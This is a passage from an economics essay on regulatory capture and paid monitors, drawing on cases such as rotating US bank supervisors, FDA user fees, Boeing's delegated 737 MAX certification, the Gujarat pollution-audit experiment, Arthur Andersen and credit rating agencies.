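However, catching half of all misses takes a lot of back-checking. If a back-check also has a detection probability of 0.8, the second inspector must revisit 62.5 per cent of the firms where the auditor reported nothing. That is five times the 12.5 per cent inspection rate that a regulator able to commit needs to deter violations directly. If each back-check cost as much as an inspection, the government would do better to inspect the firms itself. Back-checks are good value when they cost much less than the original work, for example when someone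 repeats a single measurement, as in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

The government could also back-check less. The auditor in the example starts to look once back-checks catch 16 per cent of its misses, which requires revisiting a fifth of the firms. At that point the violation rate is still close to 100 per cent. Holding back part of the auditor's fee until after the back-check would make the penalty easier to collect. The second inspector also needs a reason to be thorough. If the auditors become careful, the back-checks will find little and look like an easy expense to cut.

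## Evidence from public regulators funded or staffed by industry

In a model, B can rise while everything else stays the same. This rarely happens with real regulators, because an agency that starts charging its industry usually changes its staff, workload or deadlines too. American bank supervision comes closest to allowing the comparison, because the law requires two different supervisors to take turns examining the same bank.

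### Two supervisors for the same bank

An American bank with a state charter is supervised by its state's banking department and by either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, the state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining most of these banks every 12 or 18 months, as long as the banks are healthy. Both apply the same rules. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5, which affects the bank's deposit insurance premium and its chances of getting approval for mergers and new branches. The turns follow a fixed schedule, so a bank cannot arrange to be examined by the more lenient supervisor when its loans go bad.

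*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal supervisors made 62 per cent of the downgrades and state supervisors 38 per cent, a ratio of about 1.6, although the paper describes it as almost twice as often. Where the federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve, it made 73 per cent of the downgrades. State supervisors made 55 per cent of the upgrades, so they partly undid the federal decisions. The two disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management, the part of the rating that depends most on the examiner's judgement.

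When federal examiners took their turn, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower profits. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the examiners arrived, probably because banks were preparing for a stricter examination. The true difference in strictness may therefore be larger than the ratings show.

The gap alone does not show whether state examiners were too lenient or federal examiners too harsh. But banks' lending grew no more slowly under federal examiners. States with a wider gap also had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government's 2008 rescue money. A bank whose past federal ratings exceeded its state ratings by one standard deviation more (a typical-sized difference) was 40 per cent more likely to end up in severe distress. Agarwal and colleagues warn against reading these links as cause and effect, because lenient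 supervisors were not assigned to states at random.

### How much of the gap is capture?

State banking departments charge banks for supervision, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for these examinations. The more lenient supervisor is therefore the one that depends on fees, as the theory of dependence would predict. But the state supervisor is also local and often has less money for training. The rotation provides a clean measure of the gap in leniency, but it does not show which of these differences caused it.

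Agarwal and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap by examining where and when it widened, and they found no support for capture as an explanation. They did not estimate what share of the gap is due to each possible cause, including capture.

| Possible reason for state leniency | Change of one standard deviation | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| concern for the local economy | higher unemployment | about 50% wider |
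| concern for the local economy | slower growth in house prices | about 20% wider |
| weak resources | fewer examiners who later found jobs in finance | about 25% wider |
| weak resources | less spending on training | about 10% wider |
| fees, local jobs or complexity | larger bank | about 30% wider |
| corruption | more convictions of officials, or a worse integrity ranking | no clear effect |

Unemployment has the largest effect. Downgrading a struggling bank in a recession may reduce local jobs and lending, which gives a supervisor who cares about this a reason to hold back. That reason has the same effect as B in the reporting formula, but under Wei and colleagues' definition it is capture only if the industry's influence causes it.

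The third row of the table provides most of the evidence against the idea that the revolving door makes examiners lenient. The most lenient states were those whose examiners rarely moved into finance, the opposite of what one would expect if examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job. Agarwal and colleagues infer that private employers hire good examiners, and that good examiners are strict. This is reasonable, but the rate of moves into finance is used to measure both examiners' skill and their temptation to be lenient. If both affected strictness, the data would show only which effect was stronger.

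The conclusion also changed as the paper developed. In the abstract of an earlier draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that regulatory capture and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences between states. States with more experienced examiners were more lenient in that draft, but less lenient by the 2013 version. *Inconsistent Regulators*, as published in 2014, still reports no support for self-interest and says that resources matter only "to some extent". The federal–state gap appears in every version, but comparisons among 50 states are too fragile to rule out capture.

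*Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, a working paper by Kisin and Manela (2014), examines the last open question, the role of the fees themselves. State fees rise with a bank's assets, so a department worried about losing income would be most lenient with its largest banks. The table shows that pattern. But large banks also employ more local people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to switch to another regulator, so the fees might explain anywhere from none to all of the 30 per cent.

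### When supervisors move further away

Evidence on monitoring cost is more consistent. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) finds that after an American bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place and time, which raised their risk of failure. Distance makes inspections more expensive and informal information harder to pick up, so c rises and d probably falls.

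Gopalan and colleagues acknowledge that local supervisors may grow too friendly with the banks they see every week. The closures suggest that, at these banks, the benefit of better information outweighed the added risk of capture. This is consistent with the rotation study if the problem with state supervisors is their loyalty to the local economy and their limited resources. A federal employee posted to the same town might have neither problem.

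Bank owners do not necessarily gain from weak supervision. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2020) examines an unexpected cut in the Federal Reserve's remote surveillance of some banks. The market value of these banks' shares fell by 7 per cent relative to book value. Their managers manipulated reported earnings more, and the banks seem to have spent money on internal audits to replace the lost surveillance, which had given shareholders a free check on managers. This matters for B because a manager who resents a strict report may decide how to respond to it, even when the owners would have welcomed it.

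### Medicines: fees with a clock attached

Drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Companies owe the fee when they apply, so the agency loses no money by rejecting a drug. In exchange, the FDA agreed to targets for how quickly it reviews drugs. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

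The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the deadlines did not necessarily make reviews less thorough. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested the effect of the deadlines in 2008. According to Harvard Magazine, they took the approval times of drugs with new active ingredients reviewed between 1950 and 2004, and checked which of the drugs later left the market, gained a "black box" warning (the most severe kind of label) or lost a dosage form.

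After 1992, drug approvals bunched in the two months before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved in the months after the deadline, these drugs had 5.5 times the risk of withdrawal and 4.4 times the risk of a black box warning, according to In Vivo Blog's *FDA's Roadside Bombs and Insurgents* (2008). A few weeks later, the Harvard News Office (2008) reported two to three times the risk of a safety withdrawal and two to seven times the risk of a black box warning.

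The FDA disputed the data, and its deputy director for drugs, Douglas Throckmorton, said that the agency could not reproduce the numbers and that its own were considerably different. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that he also pointed out that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. This weakens the estimate, because it leaves few later approvals for comparison, but it also confirms that the deadline governs when the agency decides.

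Carpenter then admitted mistakes that the FDA had found, but said that the agency's records also contained errors and stood by his conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after the corrections, the 88 drugs approved near their deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem, which is about 13 drugs. With so few, reclassifying three or four can change the result substantially, which helps to explain how the two sides got such different ratios from much the same history.

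The argument resumed when Carpenter and three other colleagues published a larger analysis in 2012. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors of its own. One such variable might be the difficulty of the application. When a drug is approved months after its deadline, reviewers have often sent the application back to the company with questions, so the drug differs from one approved on time in more than the hours spent reviewing it. A recent literature review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, describes the link between deadlines and safety only as potential.

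If the deadline effect is real, it works through d rather than B. The studies also cannot isolate the effect of fees, because a tax-funded agency under the same deadlines might make the same mistakes.

The arrangement remains in force in 2026. Congress renews it every five years after the FDA and the industry negotiate new targets, and the current term ends in September 2027. For drugs with new active ingredients, the review clock now starts 60 days after the application arrives, which gives reviewers two more months than they had in 2008. Although the FDA depends on the industry for money, elected officials can still cut its staff. In April 2025 the government cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, more than one in six. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* notes these cuts and raises the concern that fewer staff will be slower to notice when a medicine already on sale does harm.

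### Aircraft: the firm's employees act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do some of its work. It has relied on company engineers for decades because it lacks the staff to check every part of an airliner. At first the agency appointed individual engineers, who reported to it. In 2009 it gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, under which Boeing chose and managed a unit of employees who acted for the FAA. An FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 members.

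Boeing applied in 2012 to have the 737 MAX certified as a variant of an existing model. Boeing and the FAA agreed on which safety rules applied, and Boeing drew up plans for showing that each system met them. FAA engineers decided which plans to review themselves and which to delegate. Boeing's engineers then ran the tests and wrote the analyses. For delegated plans, members of the Boeing unit checked this work and approved it on the FAA's behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans at the start and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA issued the certificate in March 2017.

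This division of labour lowers c but places B on an individual whose salary, promotion and daily working life depend on the firm. When Boeing surveyed the unit's members in 2016, 39 per cent of those who replied had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House of Representatives transportation committee obtained the survey and published the figures in its 2020 report on the MAX.

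The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Late in development, Boeing had made the software much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew of the change but the engineers responsible for certification and the officials who set pilot training did not.

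The House committee described an earlier failure of the same kind. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged that the result would be catastrophic. Four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency, and no rule required them to. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the new model required pilots to train in a simulator. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury later acquitted the only one charged.

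The committee's majority staff wrote its report, so one party chose the emphasis, but the inspector general had no such stake and agreed that vital information did not reach the right people at the FAA. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. Those managers were public employees, so replacing the Boeing unit with civil servants would have removed only one source of pressure. Better information did not always lead to action either. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nothing changed, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

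Congress changed the system in December 2020 but did not abolish it. The FAA must now approve the people Boeing selects for the unit, and managers who pressure them risk civil penalties. The agency also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. This arrangement resembles the bank rotation and would let the FAA compare how many defects each side finds. The agency renewed Boeing's wider authorization for three years from June 2025, so in 2026 Boeing employees still certify much of the company's work.

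### Nuclear plants: compulsory fees and inspectors who move on

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also takes most of its money from the companies it oversees, but on very different terms. The law requires it to recover nearly all of its budget from them. An operating reactor pays around $5 million a year, plus an hourly charge for inspections. These fees are compulsory, which keeps B close to zero, and Congress sets the NRC's budget separately.

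The staffing also differs. At least two NRC inspectors work full time at each site. They are public employees, may not own shares in the plant's operator, and must move to another site after at most seven years. Working on site keeps them close to the plant, as the banks' supervisors were to the banks before their field offices closed. The seven-year limit is meant to prevent the long relationships in which Tirole expects collusion to grow.

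There is little evidence that resident inspectors are effective. No American reactor has melted down since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, but meltdowns are so rare that a lax regulator might have had the same record. The industry also founded its own safety body that year, and its inspections may have contributed to that record. Every American plant has resident inspectors, so they can't be compared with plants that lack them.

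The design did not prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks there and prepared an order to shut the plant down for inspection, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of inner lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the cost of stopping early.

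Neither fees nor job offers explain that decision. It looks more like the effect of Boyer and Porrini's K, the extra weight that a regulator puts on a firm's profits. Compulsory fees and rotation can keep B low, but they don't stop officials from caring about a company's finances. The nuclear regulator also faces political pressure. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, which gives it a licensing deadline similar to the one drug reviewers face.

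### Why firms hire former regulators

Critics of captured agencies often point first to officials who leave to work for the industry, though Davis-Besse involved no exchange of staff. A firm may hire a former official to reward past leniency, to buy influence or to gain someone who understands risk, and each motive leaves different evidence.

Lewis (2017), in *Have some money*, reprints the abstract of a study by Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster suggesting that financial firms hire former regulators for their skill. Between 2001 and 2015, the average number of top executives with regulatory experience per financial firm rose by 24 per cent. Share prices rose on average when firms announced such hires, and the recruits earned more than comparable executives. In the next quarter, the firms became less risky by market and accounting measures and did more to manage risk. The effect was strongest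 when recruits came from the agencies that directly monitor financial risk, and did not appear at firms that those agencies do not regulate. Shive and Forster conclude that firms hire former regulators when they see a need to reduce risk. The study found little direct evidence of favours in fines and enforcement actions.

If firms hire for this reason, B could even be negative. But the study measures what happened after the move, so it provides less evidence about how closely the official scrutinised a future employer beforehand. If the official did a favour by not opening a case, it would be difficult to see in enforcement records.

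In *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2016) read the career histories of directors at 448 American bank holding companies from 2001 to 2013 and found that 157 of the companies had at least one director with ties to a regulator. When its assets became riskier, a bank with such ties added less capital than a bank without them. Because the government insures deposits, taxpayers carried more of the extra risk, and shareholders collected larger payouts.

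Only 14 per cent of these ties came from earlier employment at a regulator. The rest came from advisory posts, such as a seat on the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank, which give the holder no say over supervision, so directors were unlikely to have learned how to outwit examiners. The advantage also appeared only when a bank had ties to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Reserve supervised it. General expertise should have helped under any agency, since all of them apply the same rules.

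Lim and colleagues found no sign of traded favours either, since the effect was no stronger in states with weaker institutions. They suggest that supervisors unconsciously trust a bank whose directors belong to their own circle. They also cite a Dutch survey which found that supervisors who had worked in finance identified more with the industry, and that this made them worse at some of their tasks. A supervisor with this bias has a B of zero and underestimates u, the chance that something is wrong. Because no favours are traded, neither a ban on taking industry jobs nor a penalty for favours would help.

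Both studies can be right, because a bank may become safer after hiring a former examiner and still hold less capital than its remaining risk requires. One weakness of the hiring study is that firms choose when to hire, so risk might have fallen anyway at a firm that had already decided to reduce it. Lim and colleagues use a bank's age to separate the effect of connections from other differences. This assumes that age affects the subsidy only through connections, but an old bank may enjoy more trust for other reasons.

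### What changes together

Each case bundles the source of the money with something else that could explain the result.

| Case | Who pays or employs the monitor | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| state and federal bank supervisors | banks pay the states; federal examinations are free | local loyalties, training, ease of switching regulator |
| drug reviews | companies pay part of the budget | deadlines and extra reviewers came with the fees |
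| Boeing's certification unit | Boeing employs the reviewers | expertise, commercial deadlines, deference by FAA managers |
| nuclear inspectors | plants pay compulsory fees | permanent presence, rotation, the industry's own inspections |

The 737 MAX best illustrates how hard it is to tell which part of an oversight arrangement to change. Boeing paid the people who checked the aircraft, and they knew more about it than the FAA did. They worked while the company was racing a rival to market. The FAA was short of staff, and Congress had encouraged it to delegate. All of these conditions favored weaker oversight, so the crashes are strong evidence against the arrangement as a whole but reveal little about which part was at fault.

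Political pressure is the only influence that a study has isolated. *Independent Regulators and Financial Stability* examines American states that placed previously independent bank regulators under their governors in the early twentieth century. After the change, fewer of the banks under a governor's control failed while the governorship was up for election. Elections for other offices had no such effect, and elections for governor did not affect failures among nationally chartered banks. The regulators oversaw the same banks under the same rules in election years as in other years. They apparently delayed bad news until after the vote, so an agency free of industry money can still have a strong reason to withhold it.

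No comparable study of these public regulators isolates the effect of who pays. Such a study would need an agency that started or stopped charging fees while its inspectors, their workload and their deadlines stayed the same. Governments rarely change funding alone. They usually reform an agency after a disaster, when they change its funding, staff and rules at once.

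## Evidence from auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, a fast-growing industrial state in India. In 2009, the researchers and the state's regulator used a lottery to decide which factories in two cities could go on choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. This random assignment makes the comparison cleaner than those in studies of public regulators.

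Gujarat had required private audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. The High Court ordered the audits, in addition to the regulator's own inspections, after farmers sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie funds evaluations of development projects, including this one. Each plant hired an audit firm, which had to visit three times a year, sample the air and wastewater, and report to the regulator.

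The rules were strict on paper, limiting an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and allowing the regulator to ban firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

### What the experiment changed

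The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile mills. The researchers put 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings by visiting unannounced to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

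Random assignment and the central pool removed most of the dependence cost, B, because a plant could no longer drop an auditor over an unfavorable report. The higher fee covered the monitoring cost, c. The back-checks and the bonus gave auditors something to lose by reporting a false reading, even if it never led to visible harm.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results were most striking for airborne dust and soot. Auditors reported 7 per cent of these plants above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Auditors placed 73 per cent of the plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, a range that kept a plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously low, but the back-checks found only 19 per cent there.

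Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 31 points. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once were 18 points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

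### Cleaner plants, with less certainty

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. This estimate is much less certain than the one for false reports, with a confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. It also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11.

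Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, describes a 28 per cent fall in "air and water pollutants", which hides this difference.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The plants that cut their pollution were mostly the worst polluters. This fits the regulator's pattern of punishment. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of those against plants less than 50 per cent above it, so moderate polluters had little to fear from honest reports. Where a regulator ignores its auditors' reports, making them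 more accurate might not reduce pollution.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They call these numbers "far from definitive", partly because the only cleanup costs included are capital costs.

A parallel experiment raised the regulator's own inspections from two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to 3ie, found that inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations in the preliminary analysis, which was not statistically significant. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same economists, suggests that the extra visits were poorly targeted. They went to plants at random, while the regulator's ordinary inspections concentrated on the worst polluters.

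### Which part did the work?

The experiment changed several things at once, a weakness it shares with the evidence on public regulators. The sample was too small to test random assignment, central payment and back-checks separately, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors centrally.

The bonus's effect is easier to isolate because the bonus started a year later. Auditors' reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new rules, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. When a plant under the old rules had recently received a surprise back-check, its auditor became more accurate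 at other plants under those rules.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If only pay rose, auditors could keep the extra money or return it to their clients. With back-checks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because plants would still choose whom to hire. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment did not test any of these changes on its own.

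A critic on the blog gulzar05 (2015) thought the main result was obvious, called the old system a straw man, and said that randomly assigned audits were already common in some Indian states for small public works such as school buildings. Duflo and colleagues said that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of, but they overlooked some exceptions. In England, for example, the Audit Commission chose the auditors of local councils for three decades. Still, few people could have guessed the size of the change in Gujarat, or that some of the worst polluters would respond to it.

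### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it needed the High Court's consent, which came in January 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random, and plants have paid a fixed fee. Random assignment was still in place for 2020–21, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

The new guidelines promised the third reform, having experts recheck auditors' work, but 3ie found in 2019 that officials were still only reading the reports at their desks. Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suspects a shortage of money or staff and the influence of existing auditors. Without these checks, an auditor can again save money by inventing readings, even if the plant can't dismiss the auditor. The 80 per cent improvement may not apply to the system Gujarat adopted.

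Other states were slower. Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) said in an order that it would pick auditors at random and pay them itself, but 3ie reports that nothing changed in practice. National rules issued in August 2025 by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of auditors but leave their fees to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, so it is unclear how far companies can still pick their own auditors. The ministry has also let private auditors visit plants to verify compliance, and some environmentalists fear this will give industry free rein, according to Hindustan Times' *Env ministry amends guidelines for industries to cut repeated renewals, compliance burden*.

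### Future fees and a large client list

Financial auditing has relied on client-paid auditors for much longer. Its best-known theory explains why these auditors might give in to a client and why they might not. In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it. Discovery corresponds to d in the inspection formula, and B affects the decision to report.

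DeAngelo traced the auditor's financial stake in keeping a client to the cost of changing auditors. A new auditor has to learn the client's books, so the existing one can charge somewhat more than its yearly costs without losing the client. The client can threaten to end those future surpluses by changing auditors. The surpluses also explain why auditors often charge less than cost in the first year, which is called low-balling. DeAngelo argued in another 1981 article that low-balling does not itself weaken independence, because the auditor has already lost that money whatever it reports, and only the future surplus can influence its report.

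But an auditor with many clients also has more future surplus to lose if the public learns that it covered something up. In an invented example, each client is worth a future surplus of $10 million, and an honest report is certain to drive the client away. B, the surplus that silence preserves, is therefore $10 million. If the auditor stays silent, it has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed and losing half of its other clients. With 11 clients, the expected cost of silence is 0.05 × 0.5 × $100 million = $2.5 million, which is less than B, so the auditor keeps quiet. With 51 clients, the expected cost is $12.5 million, so the auditor reports. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more honest, other things being equal.

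The calculation depends heavily on the chance of exposure. If that chance were 1 per cent instead of 5, the auditor would need more than 200 clients for honesty to be more profitable than dishonesty.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

An audit firm can approve misleading accounts even when the client provides only a small share of its revenue. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms in the world, earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. That was well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of around $9 billion. Yet Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts and losses in partnerships run by Enron's finance chief. Enron collapsed in December 2001.

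Enron mattered much more to the people who handled its audit than to Andersen as a whole. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep the company as a client. According to an internal email, they expressed concern about its accounting but thought its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. A few weeks later, after Enron complained, Andersen removed Carl Bass from its Enron work. Bass was an in-house accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's methods. DeAngelo's model treats the audit firm as a single decision-maker, but a partner whose career depends on one client may have a very high B even when the firm does not.

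Andersen's punishment was as severe as any the reputation theory relies on. After its staff shredded Enron documents, prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice, and many clients left. A jury convicted it in June 2002, and it soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

A single scandal does not establish how auditors usually behave when their clients pay them. In *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004), Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey compared corrections to the published accounts of about 1,000 large American companies from 1997 to 2001. Andersen's clients did not have to correct their accounts significantly more often than similar clients of other large auditors. Andersen may have been unlucky, or its rivals may have been equally lax. Since clients paid all of the auditors, the comparison cannot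 show how being paid by clients affects an auditor's work.

### Mixed evidence on fees

In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson examined 3,074 company filings from 2001, when American companies first had to disclose what they paid their auditors. Companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their earnings, while those that paid more for the audit itself showed fewer.

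Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew showed in 2003 that this result depended on how researchers measured manipulation and fees. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied whether auditors warned investors that financially distressed companies might not survive, and found no sign that auditors with larger non-audit fees held back. Concern for reputation ought to be a strong check on auditors in this setting, because a warning may anger the client, but an auditor who gives none may be embarrassed within months if the company fails.

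These studies also had no second measurement of companies' earnings comparable to Gujarat's back-checks, so researchers had to infer bad audits from unusual patterns in the accounts. Large fees are hard to interpret too, because a company may be paying for the auditor's silence or for more thorough work.

### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron, Congress left companies in charge of hiring and paying their auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 did restrict the other services an auditor could sell to its audit clients.

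China and some other countries did not let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect auditors on their territory. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compares auditors the Board could inspect with those it could not, among auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. He reports that auditors the Board could inspect gave more warnings that clients might fail and disclosed more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The two groups of auditors had not differed before inspections began. Inspection therefore appears to improve audits even when the client still pays, although countries that refused inspectors may have differed in other ways.

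Even with inspections, poor audit work is not rare. The Board found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. It mostly picks audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, but the accounts may still have been correct.

Auditors can also undermine the inspectors. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges, including that it had used stolen lists of the audits the Board planned to inspect. KPMG had hired former Board employees who brought or obtained the information, and its staff revised the paperwork for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. Duflo and colleagues worried that back-checkers in Gujarat might similarly begin colluding with auditors over time.

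### Ratings that the borrower pays for

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. For most of the twentieth century, investors paid for the ratings by buying the agencies' publications. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying, and a large railway bankruptcy in 1970 had made issuers more eager to reassure lenders.

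Of the two leading rating agencies, Moody's was charging issuers by the early 1970s, but Standard & Poor's did not start charging them for corporate bonds until 1974, which created a natural comparison. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the ratings both agencies gave to about 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

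The higher ratings could be correct, since Standard & Poor's might have been too strict before, but they rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, where the temptation was greater. This comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of who pays, because the agency kept rating the same kind of bond while its payer changed.

An issuer can also benefit from rating agencies' honest mistakes. Suppose a bond deserves a B, and each agency independently has a 20 per cent chance of giving it an A by mistake. If the issuer asks three agencies and publishes only the best rating, the bond has a 49 per cent chance of getting an A.

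In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro model issuers that shop for ratings and agencies that deliberately inflate them. An issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it, and the agency is paid only if the issuer buys. The agency weighs that fee against the future business it would lose if investors discovered the inflation. Ratings are more likely to be inflated when many investors take them at face value, and during booms, when few bonds fail and the risk of discovery is low. Competition between two agencies can produce worse results than a monopoly because it gives the issuer more chances to shop.

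One remedy is to make issuers pay before they know the rating and to publish every rating an agency produces. New York's attorney general secured an agreement on upfront payment in 2008. In 2010 the US Senate went further and voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain complex securities, much as Gujarat later assigned auditors. The final law required only a study, and the government never created the board.

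### Drivers who want to pass

In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. The state limits what garages can charge, so leniency is one of the few ways they can compete for customers. Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates, after allowing for differences between the cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

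Competitors do not choose their locations at random, and a high pass rate is only indirect evidence of cheating. But other studies support the explanation. Thomas Hubbard found that California drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Pierce and Snyder also found that inspectors who worked at several garages quickly adjusted their pass rates to each garage's habits, much as Gujarat's audit firms reported differently under different rules.

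### When a reputation is worth protecting

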